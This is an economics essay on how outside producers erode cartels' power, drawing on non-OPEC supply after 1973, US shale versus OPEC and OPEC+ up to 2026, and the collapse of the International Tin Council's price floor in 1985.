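A better test is whether the fields would have been profitable at the old price. Gately puts the price just before the first OPEC increase at about $12 a barrel in 1986 dollars. Adelman's rule of thumb for the lowest price at which a field is worth developing assumes that running costs take 5 per cent of the investment each year, output declines by 10 per cent a year and investors need a return of 21 per cent. Together these mean the owner has to recover 36 per cent of the investment a year from 365 days of output, so each barrel must bring in about a thousandth of the cost of one barrel a day of capacity. New British capacity cost about $10,700 per daily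 barrel in 1990, which implies a minimum price of about $10.50 a barrel.

By that estimate, the average British project would have covered its costs at the 1973 price, with a little left over for tax. Adelman's cost estimates were much lower than other published ones. A former official of the International Energy Agency had put the cost of new capacity outside OPEC at $70,000 per daily barrel in 1982, and the US Department of Energy estimated $36,800 for large companies in 1987–89. Adelman replied that the second figure would require a price of about $38 a barrel, when American producers were getting less than $15 and still investing.

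His reply is convincing for the late 1980s but less so for the 1970s. By 1990 companies were choosing only projects that could stay profitable at a low price, and they could often use pipelines that earlier projects had paid for. A late-1970s study for the Alaska Legislature estimated that investment costs were twice as high in the North Sea as at Prudhoe Bay. Some early North Sea platforms probably did need the higher price, though the largest fields may not have.

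Taxes weakened the incentive further. In the same study, companies were projected to earn about 19 per cent a year in the North Sea, roughly what they would earn at Prudhoe Bay if Alaska imposed a 50 per cent income tax. If governments raise taxes until companies earn an ordinary return, most of the price rise goes to the state, and companies have little more reason to drill than before. The United States held down the price of domestic oil until 1981. From 1980 to 1988 it also taxed the difference between the market price and a base price adjusted for inflation and for state taxes on extraction. This windfall profit tax raised about $79 billion before subtracting the resulting loss of income tax revenue, according to Tax Notes' *CRS Finds That Windfall Profit Tax on Crude Is 'No Cash Cow'*.

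American companies nevertheless responded when they were allowed to charge more. MERIP's *Restructuring the World Energy Industry* (1984) reports that most firms spent record amounts on exploration and production in 1981 and 1982, just after the controls ended. Output in the lower 48 states still fell, from 9.4 million barrels a day in 1970 to 8.0 million in 1976 and about 7.1 million in 1985. But the rate of decline slowed from nearly 3 per cent a year before 1976 to a little over 1 per cent afterwards. If output had kept falling at the earlier rate, it would have been about 6.2 million barrels a day in 1985. Higher prices may explain the difference of 0.9 million barrels a day, though other factors may have contributed.

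In Alaska the embargo mattered more than the price. The huge Prudhoe Bay field was unusable without a pipeline, and Congress did not settle the disputes over building one until Americans were worried about their fuel supply. The effect of the price is harder to judge in Mexico. Cantarell was so large that it would probably have been profitable at the old price, but the higher price gave the state oil company a good reason to develop it faster.

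Higher prices probably had the largest effect in countries that had produced little oil before. Brazil, Egypt, India, Malaysia and Oman doubled their combined output between 1979 and 1985, to three million barrels a day. Most of the growth among the smaller non-OPEC producers came after the second shock, some of it from places where oil was difficult to extract. In Brazil's offshore Campos Basin, for example, a company later set the world record for the deepest water in which a well had been completed.

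Geology and taxes differ so much between countries that a single account of all non-OPEC producers is likely to mislead. In *The oil price and non-OPEC supplies*, a study for the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, Seymour (1990) examined these producers country by country, from Britain and Norway to the Soviet Union and China, and offered a new interpretation of how the shocks affected supply.

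It is still possible to estimate a rough range for the effect of higher prices, leaving out the Soviet Union and China. Between 1973 and 1985, non-OPEC output grew by about 3.3 million barrels a day in the North Sea, 1.6 million in Alaska, 2.3 million in Mexico and 3.1 million among the smaller producers. Adelman's view suggests that higher prices accounted for the slower decline in the lower 48 states and perhaps half the growth of the smaller producers, or about 2.4 million in total. On a generous version of the opposite view, they accounted for the same slower decline, all the growth in Mexico and the smaller producers, and a third of the growth in the North Sea and Alaska, or about 7.9 million.

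These shares are guesses, but they show how much the estimated supply elasticity of the fringe depends on the dispute. On Gately's figures, the real price was about three times its 1970 level or higher for most of the period. The elasticity is then about 0.1 in the first case and a little under 0.4 in the second. Golombek and colleagues' estimate of 0.31 for 1986–2009 is in the upper part of that range. Even in the second case, tripling the price for a decade raised these producers' output by only about half.

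If OPEC had not raised the price, producers outside it would still have added about 5 to 10 million barrels a day by 1985, including Soviet and Chinese growth. But OPEC would have lost market share more slowly, because cheap oil would have kept consumption growing. Kemp argues that the market was on an unsustainable path before 1973, since low prices encouraged consumption but not much new supply outside OPEC.

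### Saudi Arabia absorbs the loss

OPEC announced an official price and supplied the demand that other producers left unmet at that price. When demand for its oil fell, some members had to produce less. At first, the war between Iran and Iraq caused much of the reduction. OPEC's output fell by 8.1 million barrels a day between 1979 and 1981, and those two countries accounted for 4.3 million of it. Saudi Arabia pumped slightly more in 1981 than in 1979.

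From 1981 the burden of restraint shifted to Saudi Arabia. OPEC introduced quotas in 1982, and Saudi Arabia became the swing producer, adjusting its own output to match supply to demand. Its output fell from 9.8 million barrels a day in 1981 to 6.5 million in 1982 and 3.4 million in 1985. OPEC's total output fell by 6.3 million over those four years, slightly less than the Saudi cut alone, because the other members' combined output rose by about 0.1 million. Non-OPEC producers added 4.2 million over the same period, although the real price of oil fell by nearly 40 per cent.

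Other members could discount their prices or exceed their quotas and rely on Saudi Arabia to cut its own output. Saudi Arabia could not do the same, because no other member could hold up the price if the largest one cheated. In his comment on Gately's paper, Adelman described the result as a game of chicken, with repeated Saudi threats and occasional action to make them credible.

The cuts were expensive. At the official price of $29 a barrel, Saudi output in 1984 was worth about $49 billion, including oil used at home. The government's budget was $74 billion, and the article in Resources forecast that it would sell between $13 billion and $25 billion of assets to cover the shortfall. Keeping the cuts made more sense if demand was about to recover as it had after 1975, and Gately suggests that some OPEC producers hoped it would. Demand did not recover, partly because buyers were still adjusting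 to the second shock.

In the summer of 1985 Saudi output dropped below three million barrels a day, less than a third of its 1980 level. Outside output was still growing and other members were ignoring their quotas, so the kingdom could expect to keep losing sales if it continued to cut. It began to raise output, and by the last quarter of the year it was pumping about 4.1 million barrels a day. In the first half of 1986 the price fell by more than half, to about $12 a barrel, yet non-OPEC output that year was slightly higher than in 1985.

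## Fast entry: US shale against OPEC

Producers outside OPEC kept pumping through the price collapse of 1986 because they had already paid for their platforms and pipelines. American shale companies, by contrast, must keep spending on new wells to maintain production, because a typical well loses half its output within a year. A company that stops drilling soon has much less to sell, but it can bring new oil to market within months when the price recovers.

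Shale is a dense rock that holds oil in tiny pockets. In a conventional field, oil flows through porous rock to the well under its own pressure, but it barely flows through shale. Companies therefore drill down as much as 10,000 feet, turn the drill sideways through the oil-bearing layer, and pump in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure to crack the rock. This last step, called fracturing or fracking, can take as little as two or three days. Bjørnland, Nordvik and Rohrer (2019), in *Supply Flexibility in the Shale Patch*, describe how it spread in North Dakota. The techniques had existed for some time but cost too much to use widely until the oil price rose in the 2000s. The state's output rose from about 75,000 barrels a day in April 2004 to more than a million.

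Companies often drill a shale well and leave it unfractured until the price suits them, in effect storing the oil underground. Once they decide to finish it, the well can be producing in about five days on average, according to Aastveit, Bjørnland and Gundersen (2022), in *The Price Responsiveness of Shale Producers*. Timing matters because much of the oil comes out early. Over the first two years, output from a North Dakota shale well falls by about 6.5 per cent a month, twice the rate of a conventional well, and halves in about 11 months, compared with nearly 22 for a conventional well.

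A productive shale well costs roughly a thousandth as much as an Arctic or deep-sea project, so small companies can afford to enter. The North Dakota records list 570 operators. In Aastveit and colleagues' data for 2005–2017, the five largest produced 39 per cent of that state's oil and 26 per cent of Texas's. No single company can move the world price by holding back output, so these producers fit the price-taking fringe model much better than Russia does.

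### New wells and existing wells

Newell and Prest, in *The Unconventional Oil Supply Boom*, used records of more than 150,000 wells in five states to estimate how prices affect each stage of production. Most of the response came from drilling. When the price rose by 10 per cent, companies drilled about 16 per cent more shale wells and 13 per cent more conventional ones. The extra wells were somewhat less productive, so the long-run supply elasticity was about 1.2 for shale and 1.1 for conventional oil.

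Those two elasticities are nearly the same, but a new shale well initially produces about ten times as much as a conventional one, so a similar percentage increase in drilling brings far more oil. Newell and Prest estimate that the shale boom made the American supply response 13 times larger. In their simulations, a price rise from $50 to $80 a barrel adds 0.6 million barrels a day of American output after six months, 1.4 million after a year and 4.2 million after five years. By comparison, North Sea output grew by about 3.3 million barrels a day in the twelve years after 1973.

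Bjørnland and colleagues reached a different conclusion about existing wells. They followed about 16,000 North Dakota wells month by month from 1990 to 2017 and compared changes in each well's output with changes in the spot price, for oil delivered now, and the futures price, agreed today for delivery in three months. When the spot price rose by 10 per cent and the futures price stayed the same, output from existing shale wells rose by about 7 per cent, and companies finished about 6 per cent more new shale wells. Wells less than three years old responded more strongly than older ones, and conventional wells hardly responded.

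Aastveit and colleagues tried to settle the disagreement with records of more than 200,000 shale wells in ten states. They found that it arose because Newell and Prest had left out the futures price. When they included it, existing wells responded to oil prices, mostly through delayed or repeated fracturing.

The effect of an OPEC cut on shale output depends heavily on the futures price. Aastveit and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent rise in the spot price alone increases a shale well's output by about 6 per cent, but that output falls by less than 1 per cent if the futures price also rises by 10 per cent. Owners of existing wells are mainly choosing when to sell, and they have little reason to hurry if the price will be just as high in three months. An OPEC cut that traders expect to last raises both prices, so most of the extra oil has to come from new wells. Newell and Prest note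 that getting oil from new wells takes longer than the 30 to 90 days in which a swing producer is normally expected to respond.

### Cut or keep pumping

American shale output grew from about 2.25 million barrels a day in 2012 to 4.25 million in 2014, almost as much as world oil demand did over the same period. Official forecasters underestimated this growth, much as they had underestimated non-OPEC supply in the early 1980s. Total American output in 2014 was 0.75 million barrels a day above the Energy Information Administration's January 2013 forecast.

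Brazil and Canada were increasing output too, while demand was growing more slowly than expected. Behar and Ritz (2017), in *OPEC vs US shale*, calculate that buyers needed 1.8 million barrels a day less crude from OPEC in 2014 than in 2013. That left OPEC producing about a million barrels a day more than buyers wanted. The oil price, above $100 a barrel in mid-2014, began to fall.

At its November 2014 meeting, OPEC could cut output to support the price, as it had during the financial crisis, and let outsiders keep their new customers. Or it could keep pumping and let the price fall until its high-cost rivals lost money. It chose not to cut. The Saudi oil minister, Ali Al-Naimi, said that "high efficiency producing countries are the ones that deserve market share", though he later denied having declared war on shale.

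By one common estimate, the average American shale well broke even at about $75 a barrel in 2014, with averages in different areas ranging from $56 to $85. Saudi officials believed that shale oil cost close to $100 a barrel to produce, compared with less than $10 for their own. If shale had cost $100 a barrel, a fairly small price fall would have stopped the drilling. Once a company had finished a well, keeping it going cost less than $15 a barrel, so a price of $50 could stop the company from drilling new wells, but its existing wells would go on producing.

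### When squeezing pays

Limit pricing means setting a price low enough that rivals cannot profitably enter or stay in the market, even though a higher price would earn more in the short term. In the textbook version, the dominant seller raises its price again once the rivals have left. Rivals can foresee this, so a temporary low price may not persuade them to leave for good. Shale companies can return especially quickly by resuming drilling when the price rises.

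Behar and Ritz asked whether keeping the price low permanently could still be profitable for OPEC. In their model, OPEC can accommodate shale producers by holding back its own output to get a high price while they sell all they can. Alternatively, it can squeeze them by lowering the price to the cost of producing shale oil, at which point the model assumes that all shale production stops and OPEC takes over those sales.

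In one of their examples, buyers would take 250 barrels if oil were free and one barrel less for each dollar added to the price. OPEC's oil costs nothing to produce, shale costs $50 a barrel, and nobody else sells oil. If OPEC squeezes shale out, the price is $50, and OPEC sells 200 barrels and earns $10,000. If it accommodates shale, its earnings depend on how much shale oil there is.

| Shale capacity (barrels) | 20 | 50 | 80 |
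|---|---|---|---|
| Price if OPEC accommodates | $115 | $100 | $85 |
| OPEC's sales if it accommodates | 115 | 100 | 85 |
| OPEC's profit if it accommodates | $13,225 | $10,000 | $7,225 |
| OPEC's profit if it squeezes | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Above 50 barrels of shale capacity, squeezing is more profitable than accommodating. If OPEC starts squeezing when shale capacity reaches 80 barrels, it earns less than it did when capacity was 20, but more than it would by accommodating. Behar and Ritz argue from this that falling profits alone do not show that the strategy was a mistake.

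The result depends on the cost of shale. Suppose it falls from $50 to $30 while capacity is 80 barrels. To keep shale out, OPEC then has to lower the price to $30, where it sells 220 barrels and earns $6,600. Accommodating shale is better again, because it earns OPEC $7,225.

Higher shale costs therefore favour squeezing, and so does a larger shale industry, because OPEC takes over more sales when shale production stops. Behar and Ritz identify three other conditions that favour squeezing. If OPEC members are bad at holding back output together, accommodating raises the price less, whereas squeezing requires no such discipline. Weaker demand reduces both the price and OPEC's sales if it accommodates, but only its sales if it squeezes, because the cost of shale then sets the price. More output from other non-OPEC producers has the same effect.

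They then fitted the model to the second quarter of 2014, when oil cost $106 a barrel. They put OPEC's costs at $10 and shale's at $85, and measured OPEC's ability to raise the price on a scale from just above 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfectly disciplined cartel. OPEC's actual output implied a value of 0.36. Accommodating was still the better strategy, but any one of these changes would have made it the worse one.

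| | Level in 2014 | Squeezing pays from |
|---|---|---|
| Shale capacity (million barrels a day) | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| OPEC's pricing power | 0.36 | 0.32 or lower |
| Demand at any given price | as in 2014 | 3.4 million barrels a day lower |
| Other non-OPEC capacity (million barrels a day) | 55.0 | 58.4 |
| Cost of shale oil (per barrel) | $85 | $92 |

Shale forecasts at the time pointed towards 5.5 million barrels a day, so the decision was defensible on that basis. But shale costs were already falling, and if they fell by $7 instead of rising by $7, it would take 7 million barrels a day of shale to make squeezing worthwhile. OPEC also needed enough spare capacity to replace the shale oil, and it had just enough. It could produce 41.4 million barrels a day, including natural gas liquids, and a squeeze required 39.7 million.

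The case for squeezing is weaker at the prices that followed. To reproduce a price of $55, Behar and Ritz lowered the cost of shale to that level, raised its capacity to 5.5 million barrels a day and reduced demand. Squeezing is then more profitable than accommodating only if OPEC's pricing power also drops, from 0.36 to about 0.21. At 0.36, by their formulas, accommodating gives a price of about $94 and a profit of about $2.4 billion a day, compared with $1.8 billion from squeezing.

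Much therefore depends on whether OPEC had become less able to cut together. Behar and Ritz cite press reports of widening rifts, including one that the Saudi minister had suggested meeting only once a year because there was little point in talking. These reports suggest that discipline had weakened, but not by how much. Behar and Ritz present the model as one possible economic explanation and do not claim that it is the most likely.

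OPEC may not have been trying to drive other producers out. Volkmar, in *Shale Producers' Erosion of OPEC Market Power*, fitted a dominant-firm model to monthly data from 2006 to 2016 and found that outside supply became steadily more responsive to price. This lowers OPEC's most profitable price even if its strategy stays the same. With the elasticities that Golombek and colleagues estimated and a marginal cost of $12, that price is about $50. If the elasticity of outside supply doubles to 0.6 while OPEC keeps 40 per cent of the market, it falls to about $28.

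Volkmar's explanation accounts for a lower price without assuming that OPEC planned to bankrupt American drillers. It explains the timing less well, because outside producers became more responsive over many years, whereas the price halved within one. Still, slower demand growth and rising output elsewhere could have brought the price down quickly in either case.

### The low price and its results

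Oil averaged about $50 a barrel in 2015 and less than $45 in 2016, according to Behar and Ritz, whose account ends in December 2016. OPEC raised its output by about 1.25 million barrels a day in the first year and another million in the second, taking its share of the market to 40.5 per cent. The market value of its output, including natural gas liquids, still fell from about $3.9 billion a day in the second quarter of 2014 to about $1.9 billion in 2015. Part of that fall would have occurred even if OPEC had cut output.

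By late 2016, shale output had fallen only about 16 per cent from its early 2015 peak. If companies had stopped finishing new wells, the wells opened in early 2015 would have lost more than half their output by then. Instead, companies cut their costs by finishing wells faster, using better surveys of the rock and concentrating on their best locations. The average break-even price fell from about $75 in 2014 to about $40 in 2016. Some companies had also hedged by fixing prices in advance for future output, which helped them put off bankruptcy.

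The low price also made oil companies elsewhere cut investment and postpone exploration. This affected output more slowly, because conventional projects take years to build. Much of the benefit to OPEC would therefore have come later, if it had kept the price low. Instead, it agreed in November 2016 to cut output, and Russia and other producers soon joined the cuts.

American drillers benefited from the higher price without cutting their own output. The United States produced about 9.5 million barrels of crude a day in 2015 and more than 13 million in 2025. Its companies had emerged from the period of low prices with lower costs, so each dollar that OPEC+ added to the price made more shale locations worth drilling.

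### Restraint since 2022

OPEC+ cut its output targets by 2 million barrels a day in 2022, with most members taking part, and added two more rounds of cuts from 2023. Seven countries had fully reversed the later rounds by September 2026, according to Mint, but by the end of November the group had not said when the 2022 cut would end.

Outside producers increased output throughout the reversal. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing governments, estimates that world oil supply rose by 3 million barrels a day in 2025, to about 106 million. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) attributes 1.8 million of the increase to countries outside OPEC+, mainly the United States, Canada, Brazil, Guyana and Argentina. That was about twice the growth in world demand, which rose by only about 0.85 million, so there was less room for members' oil even before they increased output.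 By mid-January 2026 the price was $16 a barrel lower than a year earlier.

This erosion by outsiders happened before the war with Iran began in late February 2026. The war has shut in a large part of the Gulf's exports. At the end of November, Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, estimated that about 4 million barrels a day of Gulf oil and petroleum products were still not reaching the market. That would be about 4 per cent of world demand.

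A loss like this raises the American share even if American output stays the same. A country that produces 13 million of the world's 82 million barrels of crude a day has a share of 15.9 per cent. If 4 million barrels a day are lost elsewhere, its share rises to 16.7 per cent. That part of the gain will disappear when the Gulf's exports recover. The Straits Times' *OPEC+ set to keep oil output unchanged* (2026) describes the United States as gaining market share, and that gain combines this effect with the earlier growth.

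The Emirates' departure in May also moved output from the members to the fringe. The table therefore uses output from December 2025, before the war, and shares for all of 2025, with and without the Emirates. The output figures for OPEC and OPEC+ come from the IEA. The shares for OPEC and for OPEC+ without its exempt countries are Energy Information Administration estimates that The Tribune reported.

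| | Crude output (million barrels a day) | Share of world crude | Share without the Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC | 28.8 | 35% | 31% |
| OPEC+ without Iran, Libya and Venezuela | 37.6 | 46% | 42% |
| All of OPEC+ | 43.3 | about 53% | about 48% |
| United States | more than 13 | about 16% | about 16% |

The Energy Information Administration's 46 per cent share for OPEC+ fits the IEA's output figures only if it leaves out Iran, Libya and Venezuela. These countries are OPEC members, but they have no output targets, so they count as part of the fringe when measuring leakage. Dividing OPEC+ crude by the IEA's total for all liquid fuels, 107.4 million barrels a day, would give a share of only 40 per cent, which understates the group's size because the total includes biofuels and liquids from natural gas.

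The war has hidden the members' problem for now. Rystad Energy, a consultancy, expects a surplus of 5 million barrels a day in 2027 even if Gulf supply only partly recovers. If that forecast is right, OPEC+ will again have to decide whether to hold back oil while its competitors keep selling.

### If shale stops growing

Some evidence supports the view that shale is maturing and this part of the fringe will shrink. Companies cut costs after 2014 partly by drilling their best locations first, and they cannot drill those again. Newell and Prest found that output per shale well fell as prices rose and companies drilled more, which probably means the additional locations were worse. Crowding may also matter, since Aastveit and colleagues found that wells less than 600 feet apart responded less to price than more widely spaced wells. Because shale wells decline quickly, output could also fall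 soon after drilling slows.

The response to the war is a partial test of Newell and Prest's simulation, in which the oil price rises from $50 to $80 a barrel. Brent rose from about $64 in January 2026 to more than $100, at least as large a rise in percentage terms. Newell and Prest projected that the United States would produce an extra 1.4 million barrels a day after a year, about four times the increase the Energy Information Administration forecasts for all producers outside OPEC+ in 2026. The figures are not directly comparable, because the war started two months into the year and the forecast is an annual average. Drillers also have good reason to expect the price to fall when the Gulf reopens, so a weak response to a wartime price does not show that they would ignore a lasting increase.

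*Cooperate or Compete*, the 2020 study from Riyadh, simulated what would happen if investment in new shale projects dropped by half and output peaked in 2025 at 12 million barrels a day instead of 17 million. The price recovered quickly, even with OPEC no longer restraining its output. It also became at least three times as variable from year to year, because there were fewer quick projects to fill a shortage. The study assumed this lower shale peak and offers no evidence that it would happen. The study also found that Saudi Arabia gains from holding back output only if other producers cooperate strongly.

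A less responsive fringe would help the members only moderately. In the long-run example, where they have 30 per cent of the market, lowering the fringe supply elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts leakage from 41 to 30 per cent and raises the members' best markup from 35 to about 42 per cent of the price.

Shale is only part of the growth in supply from outside OPEC+. Guyana's oil and most of Brazil's come from offshore fields, which take years to develop and keep producing when the price falls. If such fields replaced shale as the main source of new outside supply, OPEC+ would have more time to benefit from a cut before competitors responded. But a price war would have even less chance of driving out these producers than it had with shale.

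## A guaranteed price that pays outsiders to expand: tin

Under the tin agreements, the International Tin Council set a minimum price and bought metal to defend it, so a mine outside the agreements could sell more without lowering the price it received. By contrast, nobody guarantees the price when OPEC+ cuts output. If outsiders expand, the price falls, and the lower price discourages them from expanding further.

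In the example of the ten mines, the outsiders' extra 40 tonnes brought the price down from $1,400 to about $1,270. If the members instead guarantee $1,400, outsiders will add about 60 tonnes. Buyers want only 880 tonnes in all at that price, so the members have to buy 60 tonnes themselves or cut their sales by another 60. Either way, their revenue drops to $588,000, less than the $600,000 they earned before the restraint began. Each outsider's revenue rises from $100,000 to $161,000. Leakage is still one third, since outsiders replace 60 of the 180 tonnes that members now withhold, but the members bear its whole cost.

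A price floor of this kind subsidises every producer, member or not. Buyers pay for it through the higher price, and members support it by idling mines or stockpiling tin. Outsiders contribute nothing and face little risk of a price slump while the floor lasts.

### How the Council held the price up

The Sixth International Tin Agreement took effect provisionally on 1 July 1982. Its producing members were Australia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand and Zaire. The buffer stock manager had to keep the price within a range that the Council set. Rogers (1990), in *The International Tin Market and Public Policy*, explains that this works badly when the price is trending downwards. If the Council is slow to lower the range, the manager spends all his money on tin, and then only export controls can keep the price above the floor.

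The Council raised the price range late in 1981, although consumption that year was only 85 per cent of production, according to Mallory's *Conduct Unbecoming* (1990). It cut members' exports by 15 per cent in April 1982, deepened the cut to 36 per cent for the third quarter and renewed it for the fourth. Members' exports stayed almost 40 per cent lower for three years. The buffer stock also bought 51,665 tonnes in 1982, about a quarter of a year's world consumption, and about 9,000 more over the next two years.

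By 1985 the floor was about $12,000 a tonne. Octavio Lacombe, president of Brazil's largest tin company, said late that year that the price would have to fall by as much as a quarter, to about $9,000, before it settled. If he was right, the floor gave every seller as much as $3,000 more per tonne.

At the same two prices, members gave up revenue by cutting output. A mine that could sell 100 tonnes at $9,000 a tonne would take in $900,000. Under a 36 per cent cut, it would sell 64 tonnes at $12,000 and take in $768,000. The cut still increased the mine's profit if the other 36 tonnes would have cost more than about $3,700 a tonne to mine, which was probably true of most mines. But governments that relied on tin for jobs and export earnings lost some of both.

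### Brazil's cheap tin

Brazil never joined the tin agreements. Lacombe's company, Paranapanema, began work in the Amazon in 1969 and started commercial production in 1971, when Brazil was still importing tin from Bolivia. Brazil was exporting by 1978, and its output then grew by up to 35 per cent a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil Producer Says Tin Prices Should Fall*. By 1985 Paranapanema produced 70 per cent of the country's tin.

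Brazil mined 6,900 tonnes of tin in 1980. By the time Lacombe spoke in 1985, it had already mined about 26,000 tonnes that year, which made it the second-largest producer after Malaysia. Output had grown by an average of about 30 per cent a year. Steady growth at that rate would put 1984 output at about 20,000 tonnes. Actual growth was probably less even, but the estimate is consistent with the 14,278 tonnes that Brazil exported in 1984. Exports had risen by more than half in a year and made up over a tenth of the world total.

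A subsidy of $3,000 a tonne on 26,000 tonnes gave Brazilian miners an extra $78 million a year. Investors seem to have valued the price floor too. Mallory notes that Paranapanema's share price halved within two weeks after the Council suspended its purchases, though shareholders may also have feared that creditors would sell off the Council's tin stock.

Lacombe nevertheless wanted a lower price and told the newspaper that "free trade is the only reality". Brazil's mines had the lowest costs in the world, so they could survive a price fall that would close many of their competitors.

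The price more than halved after the collapse, yet Brazil's mine output grew from 44,000 tonnes in 1988 to nearly 55,000 in 1989. Prices had partly recovered by then, and new deposits helped, but most of Brazil's growth up to 1985 would probably have been profitable without the price floor. The subsidy therefore raised Paranapanema's profits more than Brazil's output, although higher profits may have helped the company expand sooner.

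Rogers, by contrast, argues that export controls discouraged new investment and made it hard for new producers to enter the market, so that low-cost mines expanded only after the agreements collapsed. This is truer of the members than of Brazil, because a new mine in Thailand or Malaysia needed part of a shrinking national quota and a new mine in the Amazon did not. Rogers is more convincing about old mines. In the 1970s the most expensive producers had costs three times those of the cheapest, and the supported price kept them open.

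### Tin from Bolivia, China, smugglers and a stockpile

Many of those expensive mines were in Bolivia, which had been a member since 1956. It wanted a high price range and generous quotas for high-cost countries, and it stayed out of the Sixth Agreement. Bolivia mined 27,500 tonnes in 1980, so its departure removed about 12 per cent of world output from the Council's control. Unlike the Emirates after leaving OPEC, Bolivia did not expand. It mined only 20,000 to 25,000 tonnes a year before the collapse and 8,129 tonnes in 1987. The Council could no longer restrict Bolivia's exports but continued to support the price Bolivia received.

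China was a small exporter in 1981, with about 3 per cent of the world's tin metal exports, according to UNCTAD's *Market Situation and Outlook for Tin, 1994* (1995), a report by the United Nations trade and development secretariat. Its mines produced 16,000 tonnes in 1980 and 22,000 in 1985, and most of its expansion came later.

Smuggling moved about as much tin as Brazil exported. When a government limits exports, miners with ore they cannot legally sell will accept less than the world price, and smugglers can keep the difference. In 1984 smugglers in Southeast Asia brought roughly 14,000 tonnes onto the market, most of it presumably as concentrate, the partly processed ore that mines send to smelters. The miners worked in member countries, so members had failed to enforce their own limits, but the smuggled tin weakened the price support just as Brazil's did.

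The United States supplied tin from a stockpile without mining any. It began the strategic stockpile around the time of the Second World War, and by 1955 held 350,000 tonnes, enough for two years of world consumption. It later decided that it needed much less, and sold 183,706 tonnes between 1962 and 1989, an average of about 6,600 a year. A government can sell stockpiled metal without the delay of opening a mine, and at almost any price because it has already paid for the metal.

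American officials usually sold tin slowly, and mostly when prices were high, because producing countries pressed them not to disrupt the market. A 1976 study by the economists Smith and Schink concluded that these sales did more than the Council to steady the price. But as the Fifth Agreement was ending, the United States, then a member, sold heavily. Malaysia responded by secretly buying tin to push the price up. In 1986 its government admitted that it had been the "mystery buyer" and had lost millions of dollars. While it lasted, the buying benefited everyone with tin to sell, including the American government.

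### The members' shrinking share

In 1929, tin companies with about a fifth of world output tried to hold the price up, and Witzig lists continued high production by non-members among the reasons they failed. A 1930s treaty set the permissible level of outsiders' production at 25 per cent of world output. Rogers estimates that members of the post-war agreements mined about 90 per cent of the world's tin when the series began.

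The table shows UNCTAD figures for mine output in thousands of tonnes. It groups countries in all years by their position under the Sixth Agreement, although Bolivia belonged to the earlier agreements.

| | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 73.8 | 61.4 | 28.5 | 10.4 |
| Indonesia | 19.1 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 28.6 |
| Thailand | 21.8 | 33.7 | 14.4 | 7.5 |
| Australia and Nigeria | 16.8 | 14.1 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
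| **Members** | 131.5 | 141.7 | 82.2 | 54.7 |
| Brazil | 3.6 | 6.9 | 40.4 | 25.9 |
| Bolivia | 30.1 | 27.5 | 17.2 | 18.6 |
| China | 22.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 51.0 |
| Soviet Union (former) | 10.0 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| Peru | 0.1 | 1.1 | 5.2 | 14.3 |
| Other countries | 20.6 | 26.7 | 18.5 | 14.8 |
| World | 217.9 | 235.9 | 222.5 | 189.3 |
| Members' share | 60% | 60% | 37% | 29% |

Zaire was also a member, but UNCTAD's table includes it under other countries, so the members' true share was slightly higher than the table shows. The Soviet Union and China used most of their own tin in 1980. Excluding them, the members' share that year was about 70 per cent, and counting Bolivia as a member would have raised it to 83 per cent. Much of the later fall in the members' output came after 1985, when the price floor no longer supported their high-cost mines.

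### Outside supply or fewer tin cans?

Demand was weak as well. World tin consumption stayed between 200,000 and 220,000 tonnes a year from the late 1950s to the mid-1980s, while aluminium consumption grew several times over. Tinplate, the tin-coated steel used for cans, accounted for 40 per cent of tin use in the main consuming countries in 1963, 32 per cent in 1983 and 23 per cent in 1992. Drinks companies had switched to aluminium cans, and new uses in solder and chemicals did little more than offset this loss.

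The high price contributed to this. Rogers cites evidence that the price encouraged manufacturers, especially in the United States, to use less tin or replace it, so the price floor also helped aluminium producers. In the early 1980s a severe recession reduced consumption further.

The surplus existed before Brazil became important. In 1980 mines outside the Soviet Union and China produced roughly 200,000 tonnes, about 25,000 more than buyers used, and Brazil mined only 6,900. Members had caused much of the excess. Between 1970 and 1980, as the price rose, Indonesia and Thailand raised their combined annual output by 25,000 tonnes, twice as much as Malaysia's fell. The Northern Miner's retrospective also blames the major producers for the initial overproduction.

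Outside supply mattered more once the members had cut output. By 1981 the surplus was about 30,000 tonnes a year. A 36 per cent cut from the members' 1980 output would have removed about 51,000 tonnes, leaving a shortage of about 20,000 that the Council could have met from its stock. But Brazil's exports rose by about 10,000 tonnes between 1981 and 1984, judging by its 1981 share of world exports, and smugglers supplied roughly another 14,000. Together they replaced almost half of the cut and filled the whole shortage, and the Council was still buying tin for its buffer stock in 1984.

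These rough estimates assume there was little smuggling before the controls. They suggest that weak demand and the members' own mines created the Council's tin stock, and that outsiders and smugglers then prevented the Council from selling it.

### Why the money ran out

*Commodity Agreements and Commodity Markets*, a 1988 article by the economists Anderson and Gilbert that Rogers summarises, studies the collapse and concentrates on how the Council paid for its buffer stock. The agreement limited the size of the stock. The manager could borrow only against tin he had not already pledged to a lender, and he needed cash for interest.

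He found ways around these limits. Banks lent 70 to 75 per cent of the value of the tin he pledged, and he could buy more tin with the loan and pledge that as well. At 70 per cent, 100 unpledged tonnes could eventually pay for another 233. He also paid metal dealers a fee to buy tin and hold it off the market. The dealers legally owned this tin, so it did not count towards the limit.

Exchange rates made the borrowing riskier. The Council set its floor in Malaysian ringgit, which followed the US dollar, but borrowed mostly in pounds. As the dollar rose, the floor went from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to over £10,000 in early 1985. This made new purchases more expensive but also raised the value of the tin the banks held as collateral. In the spring of 1985 the pound recovered, the value of the tin fell, and the banks asked for more collateral. Anderson and Gilbert suggest that the floor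 might have held if the dollar had kept rising.

Currency movements explain well why the collapse came in 1985, but not why the Council still controlled more than 100,000 tonnes of metal and contracts, about half a year's world consumption, after three years of deep export cuts. A stronger dollar would have given the Council more time, but Brazil's output was growing by thousands of tonnes a year, and members would have had to cut exports further or borrow more to absorb it.

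In 1985 Canada, a consuming member, proposed lowering the floor price, but Malaysia opposed this and had enough votes to block it. Producers were also reluctant to tighten export controls, partly because non-members might sell more. Malaysia's minister for primary industries warned Brazil that the market could collapse unless it curbed its output, but Brazil refused to let an international body restrict its young industry. The Council defaulted that October, and the average monthly price fell from $12,389 a tonne to $5,485 by the following June.

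### The producers try again

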